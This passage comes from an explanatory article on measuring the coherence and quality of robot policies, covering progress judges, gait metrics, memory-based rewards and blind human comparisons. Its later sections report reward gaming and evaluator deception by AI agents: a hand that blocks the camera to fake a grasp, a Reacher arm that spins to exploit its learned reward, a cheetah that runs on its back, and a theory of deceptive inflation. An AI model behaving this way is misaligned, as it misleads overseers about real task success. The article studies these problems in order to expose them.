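| RDT | 38% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

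Diffusion Policy lost far less progress than the others, but it also made less progress. Only 52% of its rollouts got halfway, compared with 82% of RDT's, and it had the highest stagnation ratio. An arm that stops early scores well on jerk, and it also has little progress to undo. The newer formula removes part of this second advantage by dividing by the highest progress.

A quality score can also be nearly meaningless when a policy rarely succeeds. Liu and colleagues combine the three measures into one score for successful rollouts. On real robots, GR00T had the highest score, 92 out of 100, but succeeded in only one of 160 rollouts (0.63%). They left the combined score out of their comparison chart for real robots because most policies had succeeded too rarely.

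### Checking the judge with RoboPulse

All of this depends on whether the progress curve is accurate. Ji and colleagues built the RoboPulse test from 1,800 pairs of moments, taken from 1,622 recordings of robots and people doing 816 tasks. Both moments in a pair come from the same recording, and the judge classifies the second as closer to the goal or further from it than the first. Half the pairs show progress and half show regression, so guessing would score 50%.

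Robo-Dopamine was right on 83% of pairs. Two other process reward models, VLAC and GVL, scored 71%, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 66%. The differences were larger on small changes, where Robo-Dopamine scored 80% and Gemini 54%. But the ranking changed on pairs from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, where VLAC beat Robo-Dopamine at every size of change, by 97% to 63% on the largest changes.

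RoboPulse is a weak test of coherence. Annotators kept only phases with steady progress in one direction and discarded stretches where the robot stalled or moved back and forth. Progress labels within those phases rise with time, so a "regression" is two moments of a good run shown in reverse order. A judge could do well on these pairs and still miss a gripper slipping off a handle.

The 2026 follow-up included real setbacks. For RoboPulse++, annotators watched 700 complete rollouts and marked 2,244 intervals as rising or falling. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% for Robo-Dopamine. About 81% of the judged moments were rising (calculated from their figures), so a program that always answered "rising" would do almost as well. Robo-Dopamine recognised 92% of the rising moments but only 50% of the falling ones, so it will tend to miss lost progress and make incoherent agents look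 better than they are.

The curves do preserve information about success. Liu and colleagues counted a rollout as successful if its progress ever reached 1, then compared the resulting success rates with the official ones for 16 policies in simulation and 9 on real robots. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.96, respectively. The average errors were only about 1.5 percentage points, but we would expect small errors because most success rates were below 10%.

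### When the judge resembles the reward

Measuring coherence with Robo-Dopamine means using one learned reward to evaluate another. Tan and colleagues built Robo-Dopamine as a training signal, and an agent trained on it, or on a similar reward, may make errors that it fails to detect. For example, if neither the agent's training reward nor Robo-Dopamine penalizes gripper slips, the agent has little incentive to avoid them, and they don't lower its score. An agent trained on a reward that does penalize slips would not score higher for its better grip.

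RoboPulse answers this objection only in part. People chose the phases and key frames, so its labels don't come from the judge. But Robo-Dopamine's training data included all seven datasets that RoboPulse draws from, and the two projects share several authors and turn recordings into progress labels by nearly the same rule. RoboPulse++ answers the objection better, since about 83% of its intervals come from datasets that Tan and colleagues don't list among their training data. Robo-Dopamine's accuracy held up there, so it doesn't merely recognise familiar recordings. But it did poorly on falling moments, which is the kind of shared blind spot that the objection concerns.

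None of the five policies in the RoboTwin2.0 comparison was trained on Robo-Dopamine's reward, which rules out one direct source of bias towards them. The scores could still be biased indirectly, because the judge learned what progress looks like from successful demonstrations, some of them in RoboTwin. It may score a policy that imitates the usual route higher than one that finds a different but sensible route. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations of failures are "judge-dependent".

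In simulation, a researcher can avoid the problem by computing progress from the positions of the hand and the drawer, using a rule fixed before training. The three formulas work with any progress curve. On real robots, where those positions may be unknown, the researcher can get some protection by using two judges built on different data and reporting a difference in coherence only when it appears with both.

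### Regular gaits

A walking robot's progress curve is just the distance it has covered over time. The curve can show that the robot stalled or turned back, but not whether its legs work together. For locomotion, coherence means maintaining a regular gait. *Discovering Optimal Natural Gaits of Dissipative Systems via Virtual Energy Injection* (2025) treats a gait as a periodic motion in which the body returns to the same posture and speed after each stride, but further along the ground.

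The simplest measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Four strides of 0.5 seconds each have a coefficient of 0, while strides of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds have the same average but a coefficient of 32%. *DeepTransition* (2023) applies this measure to the duration and length of strides, on the grounds that uneven strides make a robot more likely to trip over its own legs on flat ground.

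Another approach is to measure when each foot lands. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024) measures each foot's landing time relative to the right front foot's, as a fraction of the stride. In a trot, the left hind foot lands with the right front foot, and the other two land half a stride later. Every five seconds, a program averages these timings over two strides and picks the closest of four standard gaits. If none is close, it records a transition. A robot that spends much of a rollout in transition has no sustained gait, even if it keeps moving forward.

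High return doesn't guarantee a normal gait. The HalfCheetah reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for torque. It has no term for posture, and the rollout continues if the body turns over. A cheetah that pushes itself along on its back at 5 m/s therefore gets a return of 5,000 over 1,000 steps before the penalty, the same as one that gallops at that speed. Agents sometimes learn to move on their backs. Measures of regularity wouldn't necessarily detect this, because the cheetah may kick at even intervals.

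Detecting an odd but regular gait requires comparing it with normal movement. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) compares the hip, knee and ankle angles of a simulated walker with human recordings. The training reward does not use these recordings, so the comparison avoids judging the agent by its own training signal.

Regularity isn't always desirable either. A robot on irregular ground may need to adjust every step, and *DeepTransition* acknowledges that regular strides don't necessarily help there. *CADENCE* (2026) compares a policy that doesn't follow a fixed cycle of steps with a controller that always trots. In one set of simulated trials on varied terrain, the irregular policy succeeded in 549 of 600 and the trotting controller in 504. The paper measures gaits only in successful trials. Because the trotting controller failed more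 often on the hardest terrain, the gait figures for the two controllers come from different mixes of trials. *ROOT* (2026), which scores stepping rhythm and the coordination of diagonal legs, similarly cautions that a higher or lower stepping frequency isn't in itself evidence of a better gait.

### Faults that no single step contains

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Adding the previous position to the state was enough to detect sudden changes in speed, but a lapse in coherence can span hundreds of steps.

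Suppose a reward function gives 1 for every step at which a drawer is open. One arm opens the drawer at step 60 and knocks it shut at step 200. Another opens it at step 360 and leaves it open until the rollout ends at step 500. Both drawers are open for 140 steps, so both runs have the same total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Most people would surely prefer the run that ends with an open drawer. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, training favours the first run, which has a discounted return of about 41, compared with about 2 for the second.

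A Markovian reward can still produce coherent behaviour. Opening the drawer at step 60 and leaving it open is worth 54, so the arm still loses 13 by knocking it shut. A good training algorithm would find the coherent run even though the reward doesn't measure coherence. The problem arises when the reward is fitted to people's choices. If judges dislike a run in which the arm returns to the handle for a third time, the network can only fit that judgement by changing the rewards for individual steps. It might lower the reward for approaching the handle, which the arm also has to do in a good run.

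A reward with memory can tell a first approach from a third. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) adds a hidden state $h_t$ that accumulates information as the rollout proceeds. In general form:

$$h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_t)$$

The program must learn both the reward $R$ and the rule $\delta$ for updating the memory. For the drawer, the memory could be as small as a count of earlier attempts. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) uses a machine with a limited number of memory states, which suits tasks made up of milestones. The policy also needs access to the memory, because the action with the highest reward can depend on it. Preference Transformer, the closest competitor to PAWS on Meta-World, also bases its reward on earlier steps.

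The same difficulty arises for models that judge progress. Robo-Dopamine compares two moments, while another model, RoboMeter, uses a sequence. Liu and colleagues tested both on cases where the meaning of a change depends on what happened earlier, such as undoing a completed subtask. RoboMeter recognised 90% of the moments when progress fell, and Robo-Dopamine recognised 41%. RoboMeter's advantage is specific to these cases, since it recognised only 54% of the falls in progress across all of RoboPulse++.

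*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added earlier frames to the judge's input because scenes that look alike can belong to different stages of a task. The judge's score for ordering frames correctly by progress rose from 0.967 to 0.986 on average, and from 0.906 to 0.958 on videos altered with distractions such as partly hidden objects. For the altered videos, the earlier frames came from the original successful recording. A new rollout would have no such recording, so the gain may be smaller when the judge has only the agent's own history.

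Memory in the reward network helps only if the preferences contain information about the past. A 50-step clip of an arm approaching a handle looks the same on the first attempt as on the third, so a person who sees only that clip has no reason to rate the third attempt lower. Short clips are less of a problem for regular gaits, because 50 steps at 50 commands per second cover two half-second strides. For slow manipulation tasks, training a reward function to favour coherence requires preferences over longer clips or whole rollouts.

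## Asking people to compare recorded behaviour

Measurements of jerk, path length and lost progress don't show which behaviour people prefer. An arm that pauses before it grips a handle has a worse stagnation ratio, yet a person may think the pause looks careful. The direct way to find out is to show people recordings of both agents and ask which they prefer. Christiano's contractors answered the same kind of question to train a reward, but the comparison needs more safeguards when researchers use the answers to decide which method is better.

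### The blind paired comparison

The researcher records both agents from the same starting positions and shows a judge the two rollouts side by side. The starting positions have to match because an arm that begins 10 cm from the drawer will look quicker than one that begins 40 cm away, whatever rewards they trained on. The rollouts should be a random sample from several training runs of each method, since a researcher who picks the clips can choose ones that favour one method.

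The judge doesn't know which method produced which clip, and a program decides at random which clip goes on the left. Suppose a judge can't tell the two clips in any pair apart but picks the left one 60% of the time out of habit. If one method's clips are always on the left, that method will win about 120 of 200 comparisons, which looks like a clear victory (p ≈ 0.006). If the sides are random, it will win about 100.

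The judge can also answer "not sure". Without that option, judges who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses dilute the real preferences.

Finally, the judges should not be the people who supplied the training labels. If a labeller likes a level wrist, the reward will learn to favour level wrists, and the same labeller will approve of the resulting behaviour. Their approval would show that the reward had learned their taste, but not that anyone else shares it.

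The simplest analysis is the sign test. Let $W$ be the number of trials in which judges preferred the new method and $L$ the number in which they preferred the old one, leaving out "not sure". If the judges have no overall preference, every decided trial is like a coin toss, and

$$z = \frac{W - L}{\sqrt{W + L}}$$

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

### Human-like hands

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, applied paired comparison to simulated five-fingered robot hands. The tasks included catching objects, opening doors and pulling the cap off a pen. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved many of them with twisted fingers and overstretched poses, so the researchers trained a reward for human-like motion.

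Five people watched pairs of rollouts and chose the more human-like one, or "Not Sure". They made 1,000 comparisons per round, at 10 to 20 seconds each. The learned reward takes as input only a hand's joint angles and commands over eight steps, about a third of a second, and has no information about the task. The researchers therefore added it to the task's own reward:

$$\tilde r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \, c \, \hat r_{\text{human}}$$

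where $c$ tracks the average size of the task reward and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the human one. They repeated the cycle of labelling, fitting and tuning four times. Judges then compared the tuned policies with the original ones in 500 trials per comparison:

| Comparison | Tuned preferred | Original preferred | Not sure | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, 17 training tasks | 25.1% | 22.2% | 52.7% | 0.97 |
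| After four rounds, 17 training tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 50.9% | 7.1 |
| After four rounds, 4 new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 62.1% | 4.3 |

The $z$ values are calculated from the percentages. After one round, the tuned policies won about 126 trials and lost 111, which is not a clear difference. After four rounds, they won about 179 and lost 67, a much larger gap than chance would plausibly produce.

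The first result doesn't rule out an effect from one round. The tuned policies won 53% of the decided trials. If that were the true rate, detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,200 decided trials. Even a true split of 60 to 40 would take about 190 decided trials, or nearly 400 trials in total if half the answers are "not sure".

After four rounds, the tuned policies won 36% of all trials, 73% of the trials in which judges chose a winner, and 61% if each "not sure" counts as half a win. Reporting only the 73% would hide that judges saw no clear difference in half the pairs. Ding and colleagues had told them to mark only clear preferences, so part of the high "not sure" rate comes from the instructions.

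The 500 trials also aren't fully independent, because many of them share a task, a policy or a judge. A stricter test counts each task once. After one round, the tuned policies were ahead on seven tasks, behind on eight and level on two. After four rounds, they were ahead on 15, behind on one and level on one (p-value about 0.0005), so the improvement isn't due to a few easy tasks.

A bigger problem is that the five judges had also labelled the training data. The result therefore shows that the reward captured what these five people meant by "human-like", but it is weaker evidence about other people. Five judges are also too few for a test that counts each judge once, since even a unanimous verdict would have a p-value of 0.06. All the trials after four rounds test a single sequence of learned rewards, so the researchers would have to repeat the whole process, including the labelling, to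 show that the method reliably produces good rewards.

### Preference and success in the same study

The average success rate on the training tasks fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Ding and colleagues attribute this to an extra constraint, which is plausible, but the drop is less certain than the preference result. More than a third of it comes from one task, turning an object with a single hand, where success fell from 0.98 to 0.40. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.94 for the 0.98, which is impossible for rates between 0 and 1, so the figure may be a misprint. Without this task, the averages are 0.53 and 0.48. Success fell on 11 tasks and rose on four, which is not a statistically significant difference in a sign test (p = 0.12).

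On some tasks, judges preferred one policy even though both had the same success rate. Neither policy succeeded at flipping a switch, yet judges preferred the tuned one in 32% of trials and the original in 14%. On opening a door outward, both policies succeeded 85% of the time, and judges preferred the tuned one by 48% to 15%. The door task is the closest the study comes to showing a difference in quality at equal success, but the result rests on very few decided trials, probably 17. On the pen task, the tuned policy won by the largest margin, 74% to 0%, but it also succeeded more often (0.78 against 0.66), so some of those votes may have been for getting the cap off.

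### When the researchers are the judges

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward network that takes earlier steps into account and gives some moments more weight than others. The paper compares it with two simpler networks, one that uses only the current step and one that has a memory but weights all moments equally. The human evaluation used a four-legged robot navigating a maze. The researchers, who had also supplied the training labels, compared anonymised pairs of rollouts from eight training runs per method, skipping pairs in which both agents failed equally. Over 40 trials, they preferred the agents trained with Preference Transformer to those trained with either of the other networks.

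Anonymising the clips gives some protection, but people who have spent months with a method may recognise how its agents move. The larger problem is that the agents' success rates were far apart. In these mazes the score is essentially a success rate, and Preference Transformer averaged 49, compared with 20 for the network that uses only the current step. If rollouts succeed independently, then among pairs in which at least one agent reaches the goal, only Preference Transformer's agent reaches it in about 65% and only its rival in about 15%. A judge who looked only at success would therefore have favoured Preference Transformer by a wide margin.

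Skipping double failures is reasonable, since it's hard to say which of two overturned robots is better. But to learn about quality, a researcher has to look at the pairs in which both agents succeed, and these would be only about a fifth of the remaining pairs here. The three networks' average success rates were much closer on the Robosuite manipulation tasks, at 75%, 73% and 69%. A human comparison on those tasks would have been more informative about quality, but Kim and colleagues ran theirs only on the mazes.

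### Where people and scripted teachers disagree

In the same study, Kim and colleagues measured how often a scripted teacher agreed with the human labels and found high rates of disagreement on all their tasks. In one pair, the scripted teacher preferred the robot that was closer to the goal, although it had flipped onto its back, while the human labeller preferred the one still on its feet. In another pair, the scripted teacher did not account for a two-legged walker falling down.

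The choice of teacher also affected which method looked best. These are average scores on four locomotion datasets, over eight training runs:

| Reward network | Trained on scripted labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Memory, equal weights | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

The network with equal weights came first with scripted labels, but Preference Transformer came first with human labels. This reversal is shaky because it depends on one Hopper dataset, where the standard deviation between runs was 24 to 38 points. The same dataset accounts for most of the equal-weight network's drop. The simplest network's drop is easier to believe, since most of it comes from another Hopper dataset, where its score fell from 63 with scripted labels to 12 with human labels.

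Part of the disagreement came from the instructions. The labellers had to rank a walker lower if it was about to fall or walked abnormally, for example on one leg, even if it had travelled further. They were to compare distance only when two walkers were nearly equal in these respects. The benchmark's reward combines speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort, so it can let distance outweigh a bad gait. A scripted teacher that follows this reward makes no errors by that standard, but the standard differs from the one the labellers were given.

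### The volunteer who passed over the top score

In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes six reward functions as code, and a policy is trained on each. A volunteer who never sees the task score watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The language model then uses these choices to write six new functions.

One task was to make a simulated humanoid run. In the first round, the six policies scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer ruled out the two lowest, which mostly spun around, and then chose the policy that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. In the fourth round, the volunteer again rejected the top-scoring policy, choosing one that scored 6.36 over one that scored 6.81.

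Yu and colleagues attribute the volunteer's first-round choice to a mistake rather than to a preference for something the score leaves out. The volunteer was trying to pick the fastest runner but judged speed by how soon each robot left the picture, and the robots ran in slightly different directions. A camera that follows the robot, or a speed printed on the screen, would have prevented the error. The choices still helped, since the chosen policy's score rose from 4.52 in the first round to 6.98 in the fifth.

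The code also shows how little people learn about a reward function from judging videos. Yu and colleagues describe the function chosen in the first round as penalising excessive force, but the code subtracts $0.01 \times e^{-\text{force}}$. This term is largest when the force is zero, so subtracting it slightly rewards force. The effect is far too small to notice in a video of a robot running.

Making the humanoid jump like a person was a second task, and it gives better evidence that people judge quality. The most common result was a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raises one leg and pushes off with the other. This gets the robot off the ground, so it would pass a simple test of jumping. In the first round, the volunteer rejected it in favour of a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its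 upper body before jumping.

Yu and colleagues then asked 20 new volunteers to compare this jump with the best one produced without human feedback, showing the videos in random order. Seventeen preferred the jump trained with feedback (p = 0.003). These judges had no part in the training, which is an advantage over the other two studies. However, all 20 compared the same two videos, so the result shows that people largely agree about these two jumps, but not how often training with feedback would produce a better jump.

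### Scores, choices and written reasons

Later work uses real robots and many more judges. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities compare seven robot policies. An evaluator sets up a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starts, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, which reflects the furthest point the policy reached, much like any-step success. Evaluators also choose the better policy by their own criteria and write down why.

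In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator either preferred one policy when the scores were equal or preferred the policy with the lower score. The written reasons help explain these cases. In one, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one "went straight for the drawer" while the other got distracted by plastic food. In another, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it and had to pick it up again. Other evaluators objected to sluggish movement or to a gripper that kept grabbing a cup it had already put down.

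Atreya and colleagues print seven examples of the reasons people gave. Four are about coherence, one is about speed, and two are about where an object ended up, which a finer progress score could have recorded. None mentions shaking. Because the researchers chose them as illustrations, the examples don't show how common each reason is, but they do show that people notice lapses in coherence without being prompted.

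To check the method, Atreya and colleagues ran all seven policies on every task, using 4,284 rollouts, and ranked the policies by average progress. Rankings based on human choices were closer to this reference ranking than those from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks. Because the reference ranking uses only progress scores, the check can't show whether human choices measure quality beyond progress.

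Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, with four kinds of robot and paid full-time operators. They added a tie option and asked for a difficulty rating from 1 to 10. Their main ranking doesn't use the operators' choices. It estimates an ability $\theta_p$ for each policy and a difficulty $\beta_t$ for each task from which rollouts succeeded, with the operators' difficulty ratings as a first guess at $\beta_t$:

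$$P(\text{policy } p \text{ succeeds on task } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p - \beta_t)}}$$

This makes sense when policies succeed as rarely as these did. None succeeded more than 13% of the time in any task category, so most comparisons were between two failures. If two reward-learning methods both succeeded nearly every time, the formula would give them nearly equal abilities, and the useful data would be people's choices and written reasons. Even here, 242 of the 901 comparisons between a general-purpose AI model and a specialised robot policy were tied on progress.

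### Asking about one quality at a time

Ding's judges assessed human-likeness, Yu's volunteer tried to judge speed, and RoboArena's evaluators chose their own standards. These standards can rank the same behaviour differently. On RoboEval's pot-lifting task, for example, the human demonstrators moved with more jerk than all six policies, so the smoother of two robots may also be the less human-like.

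Moving like a human isn't the same as saving energy either. Ding and colleagues expected human-like motion to save energy, and they also tried penalising torque and energy use directly. With these penalties, the average success rate on four tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.45, and on opening a bottle it fell from 0.63 to zero. The penalised hands made fewer unnecessary movements, but the researchers found them stiff, with the fingers almost straight as they tried to twist the cap. This was the researchers' own impression, because they didn't include the penalised hands in the blind comparison.

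A researcher studying smoothness should ask about it in plain words, such as "Which arm moves with fewer sudden jolts?" For coherence, the question might be "Which arm makes steadier progress, without undoing what it has done?" A judge who has just watched one arm drop a cup may also rate its movements as rougher, so it is safer to give each question to a different group of judges and to use only pairs in which both arms succeed. Matching the two recordings in each pair on duration would also keep speed from influencing the answers about smoothness.

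Some pairs should have known answers. For example, the researcher can take one simulated rollout, add a tremor and show it beside the original. If judges can't pick the steady version, the video or the question isn't good enough to test smoothness. The researcher can also show some pairs twice with the sides swapped to measure how consistent each judge is. If the study asks several questions, the results need a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's.

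It is also possible to work out from general choices what the judges rewarded. The researcher measures both rollouts in every pair and fits

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 \Delta_{\text{time}} + \beta_2 \Delta_{\text{jerk}} + \beta_3 \Delta_{\text{lost progress}})}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the amount by which rollout $A$ beats rollout $B$ on that measure. If $\beta_1$ is 0.5 per second, judges prefer a rollout that is two seconds faster, and otherwise equal, 73% of the time. This works only if the measures vary separately. If the faster arm is always the smoother one as well, no amount of data can show which of the two the judges cared about, so the researcher needs some pairs in which the faster arm is the rougher one.

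## What watching videos can establish

Judges in a blind comparison can respond only to what the recordings show. Many papers instead include videos of their agents for readers to interpret, without a blind comparison. Such videos are strong evidence for some claims and very weak evidence for others.

### What a clean set of clips leaves open

One clip is enough to prove that a behaviour or a fault occurs. If a gripper slips off the drawer handle on film, the policy has that fault, whatever its success rate. But no set of clips proves that a fault is absent. Suppose a researcher picks $n$ rollouts at random and sees no fault in any of them. With 95% confidence, the fault rate is then at most

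$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Thirty clean rollouts therefore still allow a fault rate of about 10%. Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 clean rollouts.

The same formula applies to training runs, which matter more when the claim is about a method. If five training runs each produce a policy with no fault, up to 45% of the method's runs could still produce a faulty one.

These limits hold only for rollouts chosen at random. A policy that opens the drawer 20% of the time has an 89% chance of opening it at least once in ten attempts, so a researcher who films ten attempts and publishes the best one will usually publish a success.

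### The backflip

The evidence for the best-known behaviour in this field is mainly video. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. The benchmark had no reward for backflips, so there was no return to report. The researchers answered 900 queries themselves in less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. They write that it learned to "consistently perform a backflip, land upright, and repeat", and support this with four frames from one flip and a link to a video.

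The video shows that the robot can do a backflip. Whether it does so "consistently" depends on its success rate, and the paper doesn't report how many flips the robot attempted or how often it fell.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, also compares this Hopper with one trained on a handwritten reward. Writing that reward took two hours, and the post calls the resulting backflip "a lot less elegant". This is the opinion of people who knew which clip was which, based on one clip of each. The post prints the handwritten reward, which amounts to

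$$r = \omega \, (1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,e + 0.05\,b)$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $e$ adds up each joint's command times its speed, and $b$ is the speed of backward travel. Nothing in the formula rewards an upright landing, so an awkward flip isn't surprising. Someone could have added a term for landing, and two clips can't show how that version would have looked.

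In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) measured performance instead of only viewing it. They trained Hopper robots in three ways and counted by hand how many backflips each one completed in eight seconds. In their own method, a person rates from 1 to 5 how closely the robot's movement matches a video of a backflip.

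| Training signal | Human labels | Handwritten backflip reward | Backflips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Preferences between clips | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Similarity to a video | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The first and third robots did the same number of flips, but the first scored almost six times as high. This may be because OpenAI's formula multiplies rotation by height, joint effort and backward travel, which lets a robot raise its score without completing another flip. Counting the flips revealed this mismatch, which neither the score alone nor a casual look at the video would have shown.

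A flip count is easier to check than a judgement of elegance because anyone with the video can repeat it. But Gandhi and colleagues report only the highest reward for each method, and a difference of one flip in eight seconds is very little evidence that one method is better. The preference-trained robot also learned from far fewer labels than the 900 used in 2017, so its single flip doesn't contradict the earlier result. A stronger test would define a backflip in advance, such as a full backward turn that ends on the foot, and have a program count backflips over many rollouts from several training runs.

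Kim and colleagues taught the Hopper a double backflip with 300 queries and Preference Transformer, their reward network that takes earlier steps into account. One video is enough to show that this is possible. They report that an agent whose reward uses only the current step failed to learn the double flip. A video of that failure is weaker evidence that such a reward can't teach the flip, since the agent might have succeeded with another training run or more labels.

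### The hand that seemed to grasp

Video can mislead an agent's trainers and evaluators in the same way. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp on video.

A robot hand can appear to grasp a ball by moving between it and the camera, because an image shows an object's direction but not its distance. Suppose the ball is 1 m from the camera and the hand is 0.9 m away along the same line. The hand covers the ball in the picture, much as it would in a real grasp. The main clue is that the hand looks 11% larger than it would at the ball's distance, which is hard to notice with nothing to compare it to. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A second camera at a right angle to the first would have shown the gap directly.

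If judges watching video accept covering the ball as a grasp, the error is worse than an ordinary labelling mistake because training reinforces it. Suppose a real attempt to grasp the ball succeeds 60% of the time, while covering the ball looks like a grasp every time. The learned reward then favours covering the ball. An evaluator who watches the trained agent through the same camera sees the success rate rise from 60% to 100%, when it has actually fallen to zero.

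Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a general theory. In their model, a judge who sees only part of the scene forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. The reward that training recovers is therefore the apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return, $G$. The judge's overestimate of a rollout is

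$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

If a real grasp is worth 1 and the judge is fooled completely, the false grasp has an overestimate of 1.

Lang and colleagues proved a result for cases in which the same state always produces the same picture. If the policy with the highest apparent return isn't truly the best one, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways. In deceptive inflation, judges overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy. In overjustification, it gives up some true return on behavior that looks better to judges. For example, an arm that turns every object towards the camera after grasping it may look careful on video, but the turn lengthens the path and doesn't help with the task. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and judges who follow an idealized mathematical model, and the researchers expect real judges to cause problems at least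 as bad.

The problem remains when an AI judge replaces the person. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel.

### What else the camera leaves out

Contact force is almost invisible in video. If a gripper and a drawer handle together give way by 1 mm under 50 newtons, they give way by 0.1 mm under 5 newtons. In a clip where each pixel covers 5 mm, the two grips look identical. Yet force can determine whether a run is acceptable. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) uses a task in which a simulated robot scratches a patient's itch, and a scratch counts only if the force stays below a limit.

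Viewers can't see shaking in a video if the frame rate or resolution is too low, and they can't see anything outside the frame. In the instructions for a pendulum task, Christiano warned contractors to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen.

A video also can't show what the agent would have done in a different scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) wanted a robot arm to avoid passing over a laptop that had a cup beside it, so they trained several models on examples of the arm moving away. All of the models penalised the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, rather than learning that the laptop was the reason to move away. As long as nobody moved the laptop, a video would have shown the arm avoiding it.

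The researchers found the fault by mapping the learned penalty across the arm's reach and checking the map with the laptop in a new place. The penalty was still at the laptop's old position. They then trained on examples in which the arm repeated the same motion while the laptop moved, and one of their models learned to tie the penalty to the laptop.

When a simulator can measure an outcome, it is safer to use those measurements instead of images. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated joint positions and contacts to show that training on a camera-based reward made a robot open the wrong drawer more often, even as its success rate rose.

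### Plotting the reward beside the video

A learned reward function gives a number for every step, so a researcher can plot the numbers under the video and see which moments score highest. OpenAI's 2017 post has an early version, in which a bar beside each video game shows the predicted human approval of the agent's current behaviour.

Kim and colleagues plotted the learned reward and the importance weight over two clips of the four-legged robot in a large maze, one successful and one failed. The importance weight determines how much each moment counts when the network predicts a person's choice. In the successful clip, the reward rises as the robot approaches the goal. In the failed clip, it stays low while the robot struggles in a corner and drops when the robot flips over. The weight spikes when the robot turns towards the goal in the successful clip and when it flips in the failed one.

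The policy trains on the rewards without the weights, so the reward curve is the one that matters for behaviour. A spike in the weight at the moment of the flip shows that the flip is important to the network's prediction of choices, but not that the policy was penalised by that amount.

Both reward curves look sensible, but many different reward functions would produce similar ones. A reward for distance from the starting point, for example, would rise during the successful clip and stay flat while the other robot was stuck. It would fail in any maze where the route to the goal doubles back. Two clips from one maze aren't enough to distinguish this reward from one that measures progress toward the goal.

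The curves also do not predict how well an agent will perform. On the dataset that supplied the two clips, agents trained with Preference Transformer scored 42, close to the 49 scored by agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. On the other large-maze dataset, they scored only 20, compared with 44 for the benchmark's reward, a gap that the two curves gave no reason to expect.

Tien and colleagues found a more serious problem. They trained rewards on 52,326 preferences from a scripted teacher, far more than most studies use. In one task, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. The learned reward ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly and scored a successful reach above an ordinary failure in which the arm folds up, so a plot of those two runs would not have revealed the problem.

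The policy trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun it very fast. This policy reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, yet its average return under the learned reward was 45, compared with 3 for the other policy. The preference data contained too little fast spinning to reveal that the learned reward overvalued it. Plots of a learned reward over recorded successes and failures therefore test it only where it is most likely to be right, and the runs of a policy trained to maximise it are a harder test.

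These plots also need careful reading because very different curves can encourage the same behaviour. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. In a task that continues indefinitely, this doesn't change which policy is best. For example, let $\Phi$ be 10 whenever the hand is on the drawer handle and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. The added term raises the curve by 9.9 when the hand arrives and lowers it by 0.1 at every later step that the hand stays there. After discounting, those small losses add up to 9.9, so the jump gives the arm no net reason to touch the handle.

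In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler, equivalent one and plot that instead. They found that the simplified rewards were often much easier to understand.

### Saliency maps

Plotting the reward shows when it is high, but not which part of the scene made it high. A saliency map is meant to show this. The simplest kind calculates how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. For images, an occlusion map blurs one region at a time and records how much the reward changes.

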